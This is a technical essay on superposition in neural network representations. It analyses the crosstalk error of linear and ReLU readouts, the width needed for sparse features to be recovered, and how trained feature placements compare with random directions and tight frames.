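If every full-rank placement gives the best linear readout the same error, training a network on that error does not favour superposition. Linda and Phil argue this in a LessWrong post, *MSE loss does not generate superposition* (MSE is mean squared error). Linda had trained toy networks to represent more small circuits than they had neurons. Adding noise to the inputs made the networks spread each circuit over fewer neurons, as she had expected, but the number fell almost as low as it could, and superposition seemed to provide no benefit that would limit the fall.

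The post considers n on/off features, exactly k of them active, and a linear readout from m neurons. With one feature per neuron, the network knows m features exactly and guesses zero for the rest. Each missing feature is active with probability k/n, so the total squared error is

$$k\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)$$

Alternatively, n/m features can share each neuron. When a neuron is active, the readout reports a value g for all the features that share it, which gives an error of (1 − g)² for the active one and g² for each of the others. The best g is m/n, and the total error is the same as before, if one ignores the rare inputs on which two active features share a neuron. With random directions and one common gain, the total is

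$$k\,\frac{n-1}{n-1+m}$$

which is larger. For the running example with exactly 16 active features, these totals are 12.0 and 12.8.

Linda and Phil then tried more symmetrical placements with one active feature. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane give an error of 1/3, and four directions pointing to the corners of a regular tetrahedron give 1/4. Both values equal 1 − m/n, so these well-spread placements only match dedicated storage.

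They also trained linear autoencoders on three, four or five features in two dimensions with one active feature, and on five features with two active. The encoder and decoder had separate weights and no bias. Each configuration ran five times under each of four losses:

- Squared error produced no clear pattern with one active feature, and directions often nearly coincided.
- The fourth power of the error kept directions away from one another and from one another's opposites.
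- Binary cross-entropy, which treats each feature as a separate yes-or-no question, spread out three features well. With four or five it stored two nearly perpendicular features and gave up on the others.
- Cross-entropy, which treats the features as competing answers, arguably produced the clearest superposition, but it only makes sense with one active feature.

The comparison changes more than the loss, because both cross-entropy losses pass the outputs through a nonlinear function before scoring them. Only squared error and the fourth power use the same linear readout. The fourth power penalizes one large error more than many small ones, which discourages directions that coincide.

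Linda and Phil acknowledge several gaps in the mathematics. They used random directions to represent superposition although better placements exist, their totals for orthogonal storage are only approximate when several features are active, and they did not examine inputs with fewer than k active features. They also suspected that every embedding that uses all the neurons gives the same error when one feature is active, but had no proof they trusted. This follows from the rank argument above. If each of the n features is equally likely to be active, the expected error is exactly 1/n times the sum of the squared entries of $V^\top W - I$, and its minimum over V is 1 − m/n for every W of rank m.

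When more than one feature is active, fixing the number of active features makes the features slightly dependent, and dedicated storage and superposition no longer tie. For five features in two dimensions, with exactly two active and no constant in the readout, the best linear readout leaves a total error of 1.08 with dedicated storage, but 0.90 if the encoder preserves the pattern in which all features are equally active. The effect is small in large layers. Unequal importance favours dedicated storage instead, which is why the linear version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model learned no superposition.

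The post cites a toy model that others had taken for an example of computation in superposition. The model appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, at a lower loss than computing 50 of the functions perfectly would give. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces this advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets. The advantage grew with the strength of the mixing and vanished without it. A loss below that of dedicated storage therefore does not establish superposition, since correlations in the data or the targets can also produce such a loss.

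The post's headline claim is too broad because it holds only for linear readouts. Elhage and colleagues also trained their ReLU network on squared error, and it learned superposition. Shi and colleagues give the smallest case, two on/off features stored in opposite directions along a single line. The best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained at every p, while a ReLU readout leaves a fraction p/(1 − p) unexplained, or 0.4 per cent at p = 1/256.

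## How much crosstalk can a threshold or ReLU remove?

In the running example, the best linear readout leaves 75 per cent of the variance unexplained, mostly because it shrinks the few active features along with the crosstalk. A decoder that sets small readings to zero can remove the crosstalk from most inactive features and still keep the active ones near full strength.

### A threshold at one half

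Suppose features are either on or off, and the decoder reports a feature as active whenever its tied readout exceeds 1/2. Crosstalk causes a false alarm if it raises an inactive feature's readout above 1/2, and a miss if it lowers an active feature's readout below 1/2. With exactly 16 active features, crosstalk must exceed four standard deviations to cause a false alarm, and a Gaussian approximation gives about 0.13 false alarms per input.

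Misses are much rarer, at about 0.0003 per input, mainly because there are only 16 active features to miss.

Since false alarms outnumber misses by more than 400 to 1, a higher threshold works better. The total number of errors is smallest at the level where a reading is equally likely to come from an active or an inactive feature:

$$\tau = \frac12 + \frac{k}{m}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

In the running example, this threshold is 0.587. False alarms and misses then each occur about 0.005 times per input, so total errors per input fall from 0.13 at a threshold of 1/2 to 0.01. If the number of active features varies, the crosstalk has fatter tails, and the totals rise to 0.38 at a threshold of 1/2 and about 0.05 at 0.587.

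Any other noise in the activation leaves less of the margin for crosstalk, because the variances add. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.062 in each coordinate would raise the number of false alarms per input from 0.13 to 0.7 at a threshold of 1/2.

### Where the logarithm comes from

The chance that Gaussian crosstalk with variance k/m exceeds 1/2 is at most half of $e^{-m/8k}$. The expected number of false alarms among n features is therefore at most

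$$\frac{n}{2}\,e^{-m/8k}$$

This bound falls to 1/2 when

$$m = 8k\ln n$$

This rule requires 1065 dimensions for the running example, which has 1024. The bound is somewhat loose, and at 1065 dimensions the expected number of false alarms is about 0.1.

Adding up Vompa's bound on large crosstalk over all n readings gives a version with a guaranteed failure rate. With random directions and at most k active features of strength 1 or less,

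$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

dimensions keep the crosstalk on every reading below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 1/2 and a failure rate of 1 per cent, the running example would need 1743 dimensions. The Gaussian estimate for false alarms alone is about 1340.

If an active feature has strength 1/2 while others have strength 1, separating the weaker feature from the inactive ones requires reducing the tolerance from 1/2 to 1/4. By the formula, this quadruples the required width.

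A better threshold lowers the requirement for on/off features. False alarms can come from n features, but misses only from k, so the threshold can sit closer to 1 than to 0. Leaving room for both gives

$$m \approx 2k\left(\sqrt{\ln n}+\sqrt{\ln k}\right)^2$$

or about 660 dimensions in the running example. The width still grows in proportion to k, up to logarithms.

This calculation resolves the argument under the online post that mistook the largest overlap for the typical one. The post's limit of m/(8 ln n) active features is the threshold rule rearranged. The commenter who objected to the logarithm concluded that the limit should be k < m. The commenter was right to object to the derivation, but k < m only ensures that crosstalk on one chosen feature is usually smaller than the signal. With 100 active features in the running example, typical crosstalk is 0.31, well below 1. But a threshold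 of 1/2 would produce about 220 false alarms and 5 misses per input, so most of the features above the threshold would be absent from the input.

The logarithm appears again because all n readings must be right at once. It belongs in the largest of n sums of ordinary overlaps, not in each overlap, where the post put it. Both derivations give a constant of 8 by coincidence. In the post, the 8 comes from its version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. In the threshold rule, it is the product of a factor of 4 from placing the threshold at half the signal and a factor of 2 from the exponent of the Gaussian tail.

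The post's estimate for graded values also holds in the same way. Distinguishing values spaced 1/L apart requires a tolerance of 1/(2L), so the required width is about 8kL² ln n. The running example is barely wide enough for on/off values with 16 active features, but with 4 it could also distinguish a half-strength value from both 0 and 1.

### Accuracy on every input

The threshold rule allows failures on rare inputs. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) ask what width is needed for a linear readout to never fail. They distinguish linear representation, where the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, where each feature has a fixed vector, called a probe, whose inner product with the activation recovers the feature's value. The recovered value must be within ε of the true value whenever at most k features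 are active and their values are between −1 and 1.

For a fixed tolerance, they prove that the width must be at least of order

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{n}{k}$$

while order $k^2 \log n$ is enough. The required width is thus nearly quadratic in k, compared with linear in the threshold rule.

The proof that this width is enough uses directions whose overlaps are all smaller than ε/k, so k overlaps cannot add up to more than ε even if they all have the same sign. With random directions and ε = 1/2, this takes about 16k² ln n dimensions. For the running example that is 34,000 dimensions, while 4096 would be enough to give each feature its own axis. With 16 active features, this construction saves dimensions only if there are more than about 44,000 features.

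The gap between k and k² comes from the signs of the overlaps. In the running example, the overlaps of 16 randomly chosen active features with a given inactive feature have mixed signs, so they partly cancel and typically sum to only 1/8. An adversary could activate the 16 features with the largest positive overlaps, which average about 0.093 and add up to a reading of 1.5 for the inactive feature. Five or six such features are enough to reach 1/2. Such sets exist for nearly every feature, but a random input almost never contains one.

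Garg and colleagues show that no cleverer placement avoids this by finding a probe that many features disturb in the same direction. They call two features interfering if the probe for either one picks up more than ε/k of the other. The table of every probe's response to every feature has rank at most m. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a table with ones on the diagonal and small entries everywhere else must have high rank. So if m is too small, every group of about n/(4k) features contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then gives a minimum number of interfering pairs. With that many pairs, at least one probe must pick up more than ε/k from each of 2k other features. At least k of these push its reading the same way, so an input with exactly those k features active has an error above k × ε/k = ε.

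The theorem applies to large systems. For k = 16 and ε = 1/2, its conditions require more than about 82,000 features, so it doesn't cover the running example.

Adding a threshold does not avoid the quadratic lower bound. Garg and colleagues extend the bound to on/off features where each probe has its own threshold and only has to classify the feature as present or absent. A bias and a ReLU don't help either, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two readings. If its outputs separate active from inactive, some threshold on the linear readings already does so. A ReLU can remove ordinary crosstalk, but it can't correct a reading when the overlaps add up instead of cancelling.

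Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that a very regular arrangement of directions, an equiangular tight frame, can at least remove the logarithm. With this arrangement, a ReLU with a suitable bias identifies the active features in every input that has up to order √m of them. For Gaussian directions, the limit is of order √(m/log n). At the size of the running example, each overlap in such a frame would have magnitude 0.027, so sixteen overlaps with the same sign would add up to 0.43, still below 1/2.

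The freedom to choose probes also weakens the link between overlap and crosstalk. Garg and colleagues construct an example in which all features point in nearly the same direction. They add one large vector to every feature direction and a second large vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every probe. These additions barely affect the readings, so the linear map still works on every k-sparse input. The example requires long vectors, because if the probes and feature directions all have length one and the readings are nearly exact, different features must be nearly perpendicular.

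### More than one pass

Reading every feature in one pass requires the quadratic width. Compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, uses decoders that examine the whole activation. One of them searches all inputs that could have produced the activation and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With a suitable placement, it recovers every input with k active features exactly from only order k log(n/k) dimensions. Shi and colleagues observe that width bounds that seem to contradict each other often differ in the decoder, the distribution of feature values or the permitted error.

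A decoder can also correct its estimate after thresholding. In iterative hard thresholding, it keeps the k largest readings, computes the activation those features would produce, and subtracts this from the actual activation. It then reads the remainder to find where the estimate was too high or too low, adjusts the estimate, and repeats. The subtraction removes crosstalk caused by correctly identified features, because the decoder can calculate that crosstalk from the known overlaps.

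Vompa built this correction into a sparse autoencoder and compared it with matching pursuit, which picks out and subtracts one feature at a time. The autoencoders had four times as many features as dimensions and allowed 32 active features. On activations from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, a single pass explained 70.0 per cent of the variance, while 16 rounds of correction explained 75.8 per cent and matching pursuit explained 76.2 per cent. On the language model Qwen3-4B, all three explained about 99.9 per cent. Replacing the real activations with the reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 0.10 with a single pass, 0.13 with 16 rounds of correction and 0.04 with matching pursuit.

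Repeated correction therefore improved results on one model and slightly worsened them on the other. Vompa attributes this to a few very large feature values in the language model, which matching pursuit removes before they can distort the rest. The true features of these models are unknown, so the comparison measures how well each method reconstructs activations, which is only indirect evidence about crosstalk.

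### The squared error of a ReLU

A ReLU with a negative bias works like a threshold that passes on the size of the reading. Write r for the tied readout, θ for the cutoff and g for the gain. The output is

$$g\,\mathrm{ReLU}(r-\theta)$$

In the toy autoencoder, g is the squared length of a feature's column in W, and the bias is −gθ.

Let the crosstalk be Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and write t = θ/σ. An inactive feature contributes an error only if its crosstalk exceeds the cutoff. Its mean squared error is

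$$g^2\sigma^2 H(t), \qquad H(t) = (1+t^2)\,Q(t) - t\,\varphi(t)$$

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and Q(t) is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. An active on/off feature almost always stays above the cutoff, so its output is g(1 − θ) plus g times the crosstalk. Adding both kinds of error and dividing by the mean square of the features, p, gives the fraction of signal energy lost:

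$$\frac{1-p}{p}\,g^2\sigma^2H(t) \;+\; \bigl(1-g(1-\theta)\bigr)^2 \;+\; g^2\sigma^2$$

For sparse features, this is almost the same as the unexplained fraction. The first term is the crosstalk that remains on inactive features, the second is the error from estimating active features too low or too high, and the third is the crosstalk on active features.

In the running example, σ is 1/8 and there are 255 inactive features for every active one. Without a cutoff, the ReLU removes only negative crosstalk, and H is 1/2. At gain 1, the error is twice the signal energy. Even with the best gain of about 0.33, the loss is 67 per cent, only a little lower than with the best linear readout.

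Raising the cutoff reduces the leak very quickly, since H falls from 0.5 at t = 0 to 0.006 at t = 2. But it also lowers every active reading by θ. At gain 1, the two effects balance when

$$(1-p)\,\bigl[\varphi(t)-t\,Q(t)\bigr] = p\,t$$

which gives t = 2.03 and a cutoff of 0.25. The loss is then about 10 per cent, and most of it comes from the lowered active readings. A higher gain can restore them, which also makes a higher cutoff affordable.

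| | Gain 1 | Best gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff θ | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Gain g | 1 | 1.47 |
| Leaked crosstalk on inactive features | 2.14% | 0.41% |
| Active features too low | 6.41% | 0.15% |
| Crosstalk on active features | 1.56% | 3.37% |
| Total loss of signal energy | 10.1% | 3.9% |

If the number of active features varies, the total losses rise to about 11 and 4.2 per cent. Both are still far below the best linear readout's 75 per cent, even though the ReLU uses only each feature's own direction.

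After tuning, most of the remaining error is crosstalk on the active features. No cutoff can remove it, because the ReLU passes it on with the signal. A hard threshold at 1/2 that outputs exactly 0 or 1 would lose only 0.8 per cent with 16 active features, because it rounds this crosstalk away. This works only because all active values are known to be 1.

Graded values are harder for a ReLU too. A higher gain can restore a single active value exactly, but if values vary, the gain that corrects the average leaves weak features too low and strong ones too high. With values spread uniformly between 0 and 2, the best cutoff and gain leave about 5.2 per cent in the running example.

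### Bias and gain when the noise is small

Guo and colleagues derive general formulas for this trade-off. For the noise variance, they assume the smallest possible mean squared overlap. If r of the n features are stored, it equals

$$\frac{r-m}{m(r-1)}$$

This is the value for a tight frame, and it approaches the random value of 1/m when r is much larger than m.

They then assume that σ is small and write the bias as −βσ, where β is the cutoff in standard deviations. For an active value v with mean $\bar v$, the best gain is approximately

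$$g \approx 1 + \frac{\bar v}{\mathbb{E}[v^2]}\,\beta\sigma$$

With this gain, and a nearly constant number of active features, the squared error per feature becomes

$$\sigma^2\left\{H(\beta) + p\left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathbb{E}[v^2]}\,\beta^2 + 1\right]\right\}$$

The β² term is the error from the lowered readings that the gain cannot correct. It is zero for on/off features. For values uniform between 0 and 2, it is a quarter of what it would be at gain 1.

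As features become sparser, the best β slowly approaches $\sqrt{2\ln(n/k)}$. When all features are stored and m is much smaller than n, the loss per feature approaches

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Var}(v)\,k^2}{nm}\,\ln\frac{n}{k}$$

Doubling the width halves this loss. Doubling the number of active features nearly quadruples it, because it doubles both the number of features that can lose accuracy and the number of sources of crosstalk.

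The approximations are only moderately accurate for the running example. With values uniform between 0 and 2, the expansion gives a loss of 4.5 per cent and the logarithmic formula 4.3 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent from the full calculation. For on/off features, the expansion gives 1.6 per cent rather than 3.9 per cent, because it assumes a gain close to 1 and the best gain is 1.47. The logarithmic formula predicts no loss in that case, because on/off values have no variance.

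### When storing every feature pays

A network can also leave some features out. It loses nearly all of a missing feature's signal energy, but that feature adds no crosstalk to the others. Guo and colleagues found that trained toy autoencoders do this when they are narrow. The features split into two groups, one with columns of roughly equal length and one with columns close to zero, even though all features are equally frequent and equally important. As the width grows, more features join the first group until all are stored.

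The optimal split follows from a short calculation. Let q be the fraction of signal energy lost if all features are stored, and let f be the fraction of features actually stored. Crosstalk falls in proportion to f, so each stored feature loses about fq of its energy. The total fraction lost is

$$f \times fq + (1-f)$$

which is smallest at f = 1/(2q), or at f = 1 if q is below 1/2. Storing everything is therefore best as soon as it loses less than half of the signal energy. Comparing the costs for one feature alone would suggest storing it whenever q is below 1. That ignores the crosstalk it adds to all the others, which doubles its cost.

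Setting the logarithmic formula for q equal to 1/2 gives the critical width

$$m^* \approx \frac{4\,\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathbb{E}[v^2]}\,k\ln\frac{n}{k}$$

For values uniform between 0 and 2, the factor in front of k is exactly 1. Below the critical width, missing features dominate the loss, which grows in proportion to k and depends only weakly on the width. Above it, crosstalk dominates, and the loss falls as 1/m.

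Even the narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions. Suppose a network stores m features on separate axes and adds one more in the direction opposite to an existing feature. If each feature is active with probability p, storing the extra one removes an error of order p. The two features interfere only when both are active, which happens with probability p². Some superposition is therefore always better than none when features are sparse and independent.

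Guo and colleagues note that the critical width has the same form as the compressed-sensing bound, and connect it with the width at which a single threshold stops working. The two widths scale in the same way, but their constants are very different. In the main experiments, with 10,000 features and 50 active on average, the formula gives a critical width of 265, and the trained networks stored all features at widths of 350 and above. The threshold rule for on/off features would require a width of about 3,700. At a width of 350, the standard deviation of the crosstalk is about 0.43, compared with an average active value of 1. A network can therefore learn to store every feature at widths far too small for a threshold to reliably identify the active ones.

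### Checks against training

The theory predicts the number of stored features and the loss with no parameters fitted to the trained networks, and both predictions agreed well with training at 10,000 features. For most comparisons, Guo and colleagues minimized the full loss numerically over the gain, the bias and the number of stored features instead of using the logarithmic formulas. When they divided the width by k ln(n/k), the transitions for different numbers of active features fell at nearly the same point. Ten repetitions with different random seeds gave almost identical results.

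Once the networks stored all features, the predicted loss was slightly too high, because trained crosstalk has a thinner positive tail than a Gaussian. With noise built from the trained overlaps instead, the formula matched the loss of networks whose columns had equal length. Treating the crosstalk as independent of the feature it disturbs was therefore a good approximation, and most of the error came from assuming a Gaussian shape.

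They also trained networks with frozen random directions, where only one shared gain and one shared bias could change. These networks could not leave features out, but their loss still followed the same general curve as the width grew, including the bend near the critical width. The bend alone is therefore weak evidence that a network has moved from storing some features to storing all of them, and the lengths of the columns are a better test.

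Results for networks with up to 65,536 features were extrapolated to the limit of very large systems. As the number of features grew at a fixed ratio of width to features, the losses of the equal-length networks approached stable values. These values came close to the theoretical limit as the features became sparser, which supports the Gaussian formula when many features are active but are still a tiny fraction of the total.

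The formula for the critical width failed one test. It implies that a larger spread of active values raises the critical width, but in training a larger spread lowered it. The full numerical calculation reproduced the trend seen in training, so the error comes from the logarithmic approximation. The approximation's constant, including the factor of 1 for values between 0 and 2, is not reliable at these sizes.

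The results change gradually as feature frequencies become unequal. When frequencies followed a mild power law, the networks stored the common features first, reached full storage at a larger width and had a lower loss than with equal frequencies. Common features took up a larger share of the dimensions and received less crosstalk, so they needed a smaller gain and a less negative bias. A theory for small differences in frequency predicted the direction of all these changes but overestimated their size. For power laws steeper than about 1/i, where i is a feature's rank by frequency, column lengths varied continuously, and features could no longer be divided into stored and missing.

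## How much better than random is a trained placement?

Training could improve on random directions in several ways, and the possible gain is very different for each. It could lower the mean squared overlap, which determines the typical crosstalk. It could lower the largest overlap, which determines the most crosstalk that one active feature can cause in another. It could also leave some overlaps large but make them negative, so that a ReLU removes the crosstalk.

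### The mean squared overlap

A tight frame has the lowest mean squared overlap of any placement, which is lower than the random value of 1/m by a fraction of about m/n. Training can therefore reduce this overlap by at most about 25 per cent at a load of 4 and 1 per cent at a load of 100.

A modest cut in variance can prevent many false alarms, because they come from the tail of the distribution. In the running example with exactly 16 active features, a tight frame lowers the crosstalk's standard deviation from 0.125 to 0.108. A threshold at 1/2 is then 4.6 standard deviations away instead of 4. If the crosstalk is Gaussian, the number of false alarms per input falls from 0.13 to 0.008.

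Squared error improves less. With the best cutoff and gain, a ReLU loses 2.6 per cent of the signal energy with a tight frame and 3.9 per cent with random placement. For active values spread uniformly between 0 and 2, the losses are 3.8 and 5.2 per cent.

At high load, even the tail hardly changes. With 102,400 features in the same 1024 dimensions and 16 of them active, a tight frame would prevent only about 8 per cent of the false alarms.

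### The largest overlap

The largest squared overlap can't be smaller than the average one, which is lowest in a tight frame. This gives the bound that Lloyd Welch published in 1974:

$$\max_{i\neq j}|w_i\cdot w_j| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

In the running example, the Welch bound is 0.027, about a sixth of the largest overlap in a typical random placement (0.167), so the potential gain is much larger than for the mean square. The gain also grows with the number of features at a fixed load, because the largest random overlap contains a factor of √(ln n) and the Welch bound does not.

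Only an equiangular tight frame reaches the bound, and such frames are rare. One restriction, which Liu and colleagues quote from frame theory, is that a real equiangular tight frame has at most

$$\frac{m(m+1)}{2}$$

directions. To see why, turn each direction w into the symmetric m-by-m matrix $ww^\top$. The inner product of two such matrices is the squared overlap of their directions. If all these squared overlaps equal the same number below 1, the matrices are linearly independent, and the space of symmetric m-by-m matrices has only m(m + 1)/2 dimensions.

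No equiangular tight frame of 4096 directions exists for m = 1024, even though 4096 is well below the limit of 524,800. If one did exist, its overlaps would all be plus or minus the Welch bound, $1/\sqrt{1365}$, so every entry of the matrix $\sqrt{1365}\,(G-I)$ would be 0, 1 or −1. Its eigenvalues would be $-\sqrt{1365}$, repeated 3072 times, and $3\sqrt{1365}$, repeated 1024 times. But because the entries are integers and $\sqrt{1365}$ is irrational, $+\sqrt{1365}$ would also have to be an eigenvalue, repeated as often as $-\sqrt{1365}$. It is not an eigenvalue, so the frame cannot exist.

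However, one construction comes very close. It starts with the 1024 axes and adds the columns of a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of ones and minus ones with perpendicular columns, divided by 32 to give them length one. Every coordinate of these new directions is ±1/32, so each overlaps with every axis by 1/32 in size. Flipping the signs of the matrix's rows in suitable patterns produces two more perpendicular sets, and directions from any two of the four sets also overlap by 1/32 in size. These sets, called mutually unbiased bases, together form a tight frame of 4096 directions with a largest overlap of 0.031.

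With 16 active on/off features, crosstalk in this placement can raise an inactive feature's readout to at most 16/32 = 0.5, and an active feature's readout never falls below 1 − 15/32 ≈ 0.53. A threshold between the two values therefore always identifies the active features. Random placement cannot guarantee this, because five or six badly chosen active features are enough to raise an inactive feature's readout to 0.5.

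On a typical input, though, the four bases are no quieter than any other tight frame, because their mean squared overlap is the same.

### Does the best placement barely differ from random?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso claim that, at least for the mean largest overlap, optimal directions do essentially no better than random ones whenever n is much smaller than $2^m$. They base this on bounds on how many points fit on a sphere, and therefore apply their formula for random directions to features in general.

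The running example is a counterexample because its 4096 features are far fewer than $2^{1024}$, yet the mean largest overlap is about 0.12 for random directions and 0.031 for the four bases.

The benchmark can also be improved. With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, its mean largest overlap is about 0.15, while the Welch bound is 0.035. Coding theory provides a better placement, which the bound alone doesn't guarantee. Kerdock codes give up to 129 mutually unbiased bases in 256 dimensions. If the 768 dimensions are split into three perpendicular blocks of 256, with about a third of the features in each, each block needs only 22 bases and no overlap exceeds 1/16, or 0.0625.

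The benchmark doesn't test the claim either. It adjusts its random directions before use by running 100 steps of gradient descent on the sum of all squared overlaps. At this load of 21, that sum can fall by at most 4.7 per cent, and the procedure doesn't target the largest overlaps, so it is unsurprising that the result still looks random.

The claim is more plausible for the larger case that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider, a billion features in about 2000 dimensions. An equiangular tight frame can have at most m(m + 1)/2 vectors, which is about two million here, so none exists for a billion features. Jain's bound on the necessary dimension contains $\ln(2+\varepsilon^2 n)$ where the random estimate contains $\ln n$. For an overlap of 0.15, these logarithms are about 17 and 21, so the two formulas nearly agree, apart from the constant that Jain leaves unspecified.

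For typical crosstalk, the claim also holds at the benchmark's size. An average input there has 34 active features, and a placement that lowers the variance of their summed crosstalk by less than 5 per cent is hardly worth looking for. The claim is wrong when applied to the largest overlap.

### Negative overlaps

A ReLU treats positive and negative crosstalk differently, but the mean square and the largest absolute overlap both ignore sign. Suppose 2048 features share 1024 dimensions, with two features on each axis pointing in opposite directions. Each feature has an overlap of −1 with its partner and 0 with every other feature, so the largest absolute overlap is 1, the worst possible value. But the ReLU removes the negative crosstalk, so errors occur only when both partners are active.

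The table compares this arrangement with two others of the same size when 8 features are active on average. The figures for the random directions and the evenly spread frame assume Gaussian crosstalk and use the best cutoff and gain. The opposite pairs need no cutoff.

| 2048 features in 1024 dimensions | Largest absolute overlap | Signal energy lost, on/off values | Signal energy lost, values uniform from 0 to 2 |
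|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | about 0.16 | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Evenly spread tight frame | as low as 0.031 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Opposite pairs | 1 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The pairs and the evenly spread frame have the same mean squared overlap, so the difference between them comes entirely from the signs and distribution of the overlaps. The difference is larger for graded values because when only one feature in a pair is active, it is recovered exactly, whatever its strength. In a spread frame, every active feature receives some crosstalk on almost every input, and the cutoff that suppresses crosstalk in the inactive features also distorts the active ones.

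For graded values, the advantage also grows with sparsity. Opposite pairs lose a fraction p/2 of the signal energy. A spread frame at the same load loses at least about p times a factor that grows roughly as log(1/p), because rarer features require a higher cutoff.

Opposite pairs work only up to a load of 2, because at most 2m directions in m dimensions can avoid positive overlaps altogether. Any further feature must overlap positively with another. In the running example, opposite pairs could hold only half of the 4096 features. Dropping the rest would lose about half of the signal energy, whereas a tight frame that stores all 4096 loses 3.8 per cent on graded values.

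Training can still shift the balance between positive and negative crosstalk at higher loads. The thinner positive tail that Guo and colleagues found in their trained networks is a mild version of this effect.

### Weights built by hand

Cowsik and colleagues tested how good trained placements are by comparing them with a placement known to be optimal in mean square. Their autoencoder has separate matrices for compressing and expanding, so a feature's reading direction may differ from its writing direction, and the Welch bound does not apply in its usual form.

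They therefore proved a similar bound for the product of the two matrices, scaled so that every diagonal entry is 1. The eigenvalue argument for the Gram matrix carries over with one change. If the matrix isn't symmetric, its squared entries can add up to more than the squared sizes of its eigenvalues, but never to less. Multiplying by the variance of a feature gives

$$\text{average crosstalk variance} \;\ge\; \left(\frac{n}{m}-1\right)\mathrm{Var}(x)$$

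Equality holds only if the product is symmetric and its nonzero eigenvalues are all equal, which makes it the Gram matrix of a tight frame. So if every feature passes through at full strength, using separate matrices cannot reduce the crosstalk any further.

The hand-built weights reach this bound. They come from an n-by-n Hadamard matrix, where n is a power of 2 and the rows and columns are numbered in binary. An entry is −1 if its row and column numbers share a 1 in an odd number of positions, and +1 otherwise. (The paper's formula instead combines the two numbers with an exclusive "or", which would produce a matrix of rank one.) Keeping m rows, chosen at random, leaves n columns of length m. Each column, divided by √m, is a feature direction.

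For the running example, this means 1024 rows of a 4096-by-4096 matrix. The full matrix has perpendicular rows of equal length, so any selection of rows gives a tight frame. The overlap between two features depends only on the positions at which their binary numbers differ, so every feature has the same 4095 overlaps in a different order, with a total squared overlap of exactly 3. This regularity produces the rug-like pattern.

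Cowsik and colleagues then tuned one gain and one bias numerically and plotted the loss against m/n, alongside those of trained autoencoders and the best linear model. The trained and hand-built weights gave essentially the same curve, which lay far below the linear model's until m came close to n.

This agreement is informative mainly at low load. At a load of 2, random directions would have twice the crosstalk variance of the hand-built ones, so a trained network that matches the hand-built weights there has achieved most of the possible reduction. At a load of 50, random directions would have nearly the same loss as the hand-built ones. The comparison doesn't include a curve for random directions, which would have shown where the gap becomes visible.

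It also suggests that the largest overlap has little effect on the loss when many features are active. In the running example, randomly chosen rows typically have a largest overlap of about 0.10, nearly four times the Welch bound. Such a placement would be unlikely to match trained networks if lowering the largest overlap reduced the loss much.

Cowsik and colleagues conclude that trained networks learn the optimal algorithm among those that treat all features alike. However, their proof assumes Gaussian crosstalk, so it does not cover opposite pairs, which also treat all features alike. With active values between 0 and 1, a load of 2 and p = 4.5 per cent, pairs would lose about 2 per cent of the signal energy, while a spread frame with Gaussian crosstalk loses about 10 per cent.

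No small group of overlaps dominated any row of the large trained networks' matrices, so these networks evidently did not form such pairs. Elhage and colleagues found that small toy networks do form them. The two probably differ because in a large network each feature starts with thousands of small overlaps, and nothing singles out one partner for it. If so, trained placements of this kind are close to the best spread frame, but not always close to the best placement.

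### Freezing the directions

A more direct way to measure the value of training is to keep the directions random and train everything else. The frozen networks of Guo and colleagues are the closest to this. Their loss followed the same general curve as that of fully trained networks.

The loads in that experiment explain much of the similarity. With 10,000 features, a width of 350 gives a load of 29, at which the best possible placement has a mean squared overlap only 3.5 per cent lower than random placement. A test at a load of 2 or 4 would be more demanding.

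The frozen networks also cannot leave features out, so at the narrowest widths some of the benefit of training comes from selecting which features to store rather than from improving the angles between them.

Chen and colleagues concluded that random directions are "near-optimal" for the middle phase of training, because learning the directions made little difference to their student network.

But the student's trainable matrix B can make up for some of the unevenness of random directions. For example, if the task is to reproduce the input, setting B to the inverse of the frame operator turns the tied readout into the best linear one. The resulting n-by-n matrix has equal nonzero eigenvalues, like that of a tight frame. A small difference between random and learned directions in this set-up therefore doesn't show that the difference would be small with a plain tied readout. The result also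 concerns the speed of learning more than the final loss.

### Toy networks with few active features

Guo et al. and Cowsik et al. studied inputs with many active features, where the sum of many overlaps hides the individual ones. Liu et al. instead trained the toy autoencoder on inputs with about one active feature each. Most of their networks had 1000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. Active values were uniform between 0 and 2, and the frequency of the feature with rank i was proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, for 17 values of α from 0 (all features equally common) to 2 (very unequal).

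Liu and colleagues controlled superposition through weight decay, a standard training technique that shrinks all weights a little at every step. Ordinary weight decay made the networks drop the rarer features. They also used a negative version, which pulls the length of each column of W towards 1. With this version, nearly all features kept a column of substantial length, even when there were 100 times as many features as dimensions.

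The set-up therefore partly imposes superposition instead of letting the loss determine whether it occurs. For equally common features, this probably makes little difference. The critical-width formula of Guo and colleagues gives about 7 dimensions for 1000 features with one active, so these networks should store every feature anyway.

In the networks with little superposition, the loss came almost entirely from the dropped features, so placement had little effect on it. With strong superposition and fairly even frequencies, the loss fell in proportion to 1/m. This was confirmed in a second set of networks, with 10,240 features and 8 to 1024 dimensions, for three shapes of frequency distribution. The fitted exponents of 1/m were 1.01 for exponentially declining frequencies, 1.0 for a power law with α = 1.2, and 0.89 for a linear decline.

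Liu and colleagues base their explanation on mean squares, not on a central limit theorem. If only feature j is active, with value v, the crosstalk on feature i is the single term $(w_i \cdot w_j)\,v$, and its contribution to the squared error scales as the squared overlap, $(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$. The mean squared overlap is about 1/m when n is much larger than m, so the loss should be proportional to 1/m.

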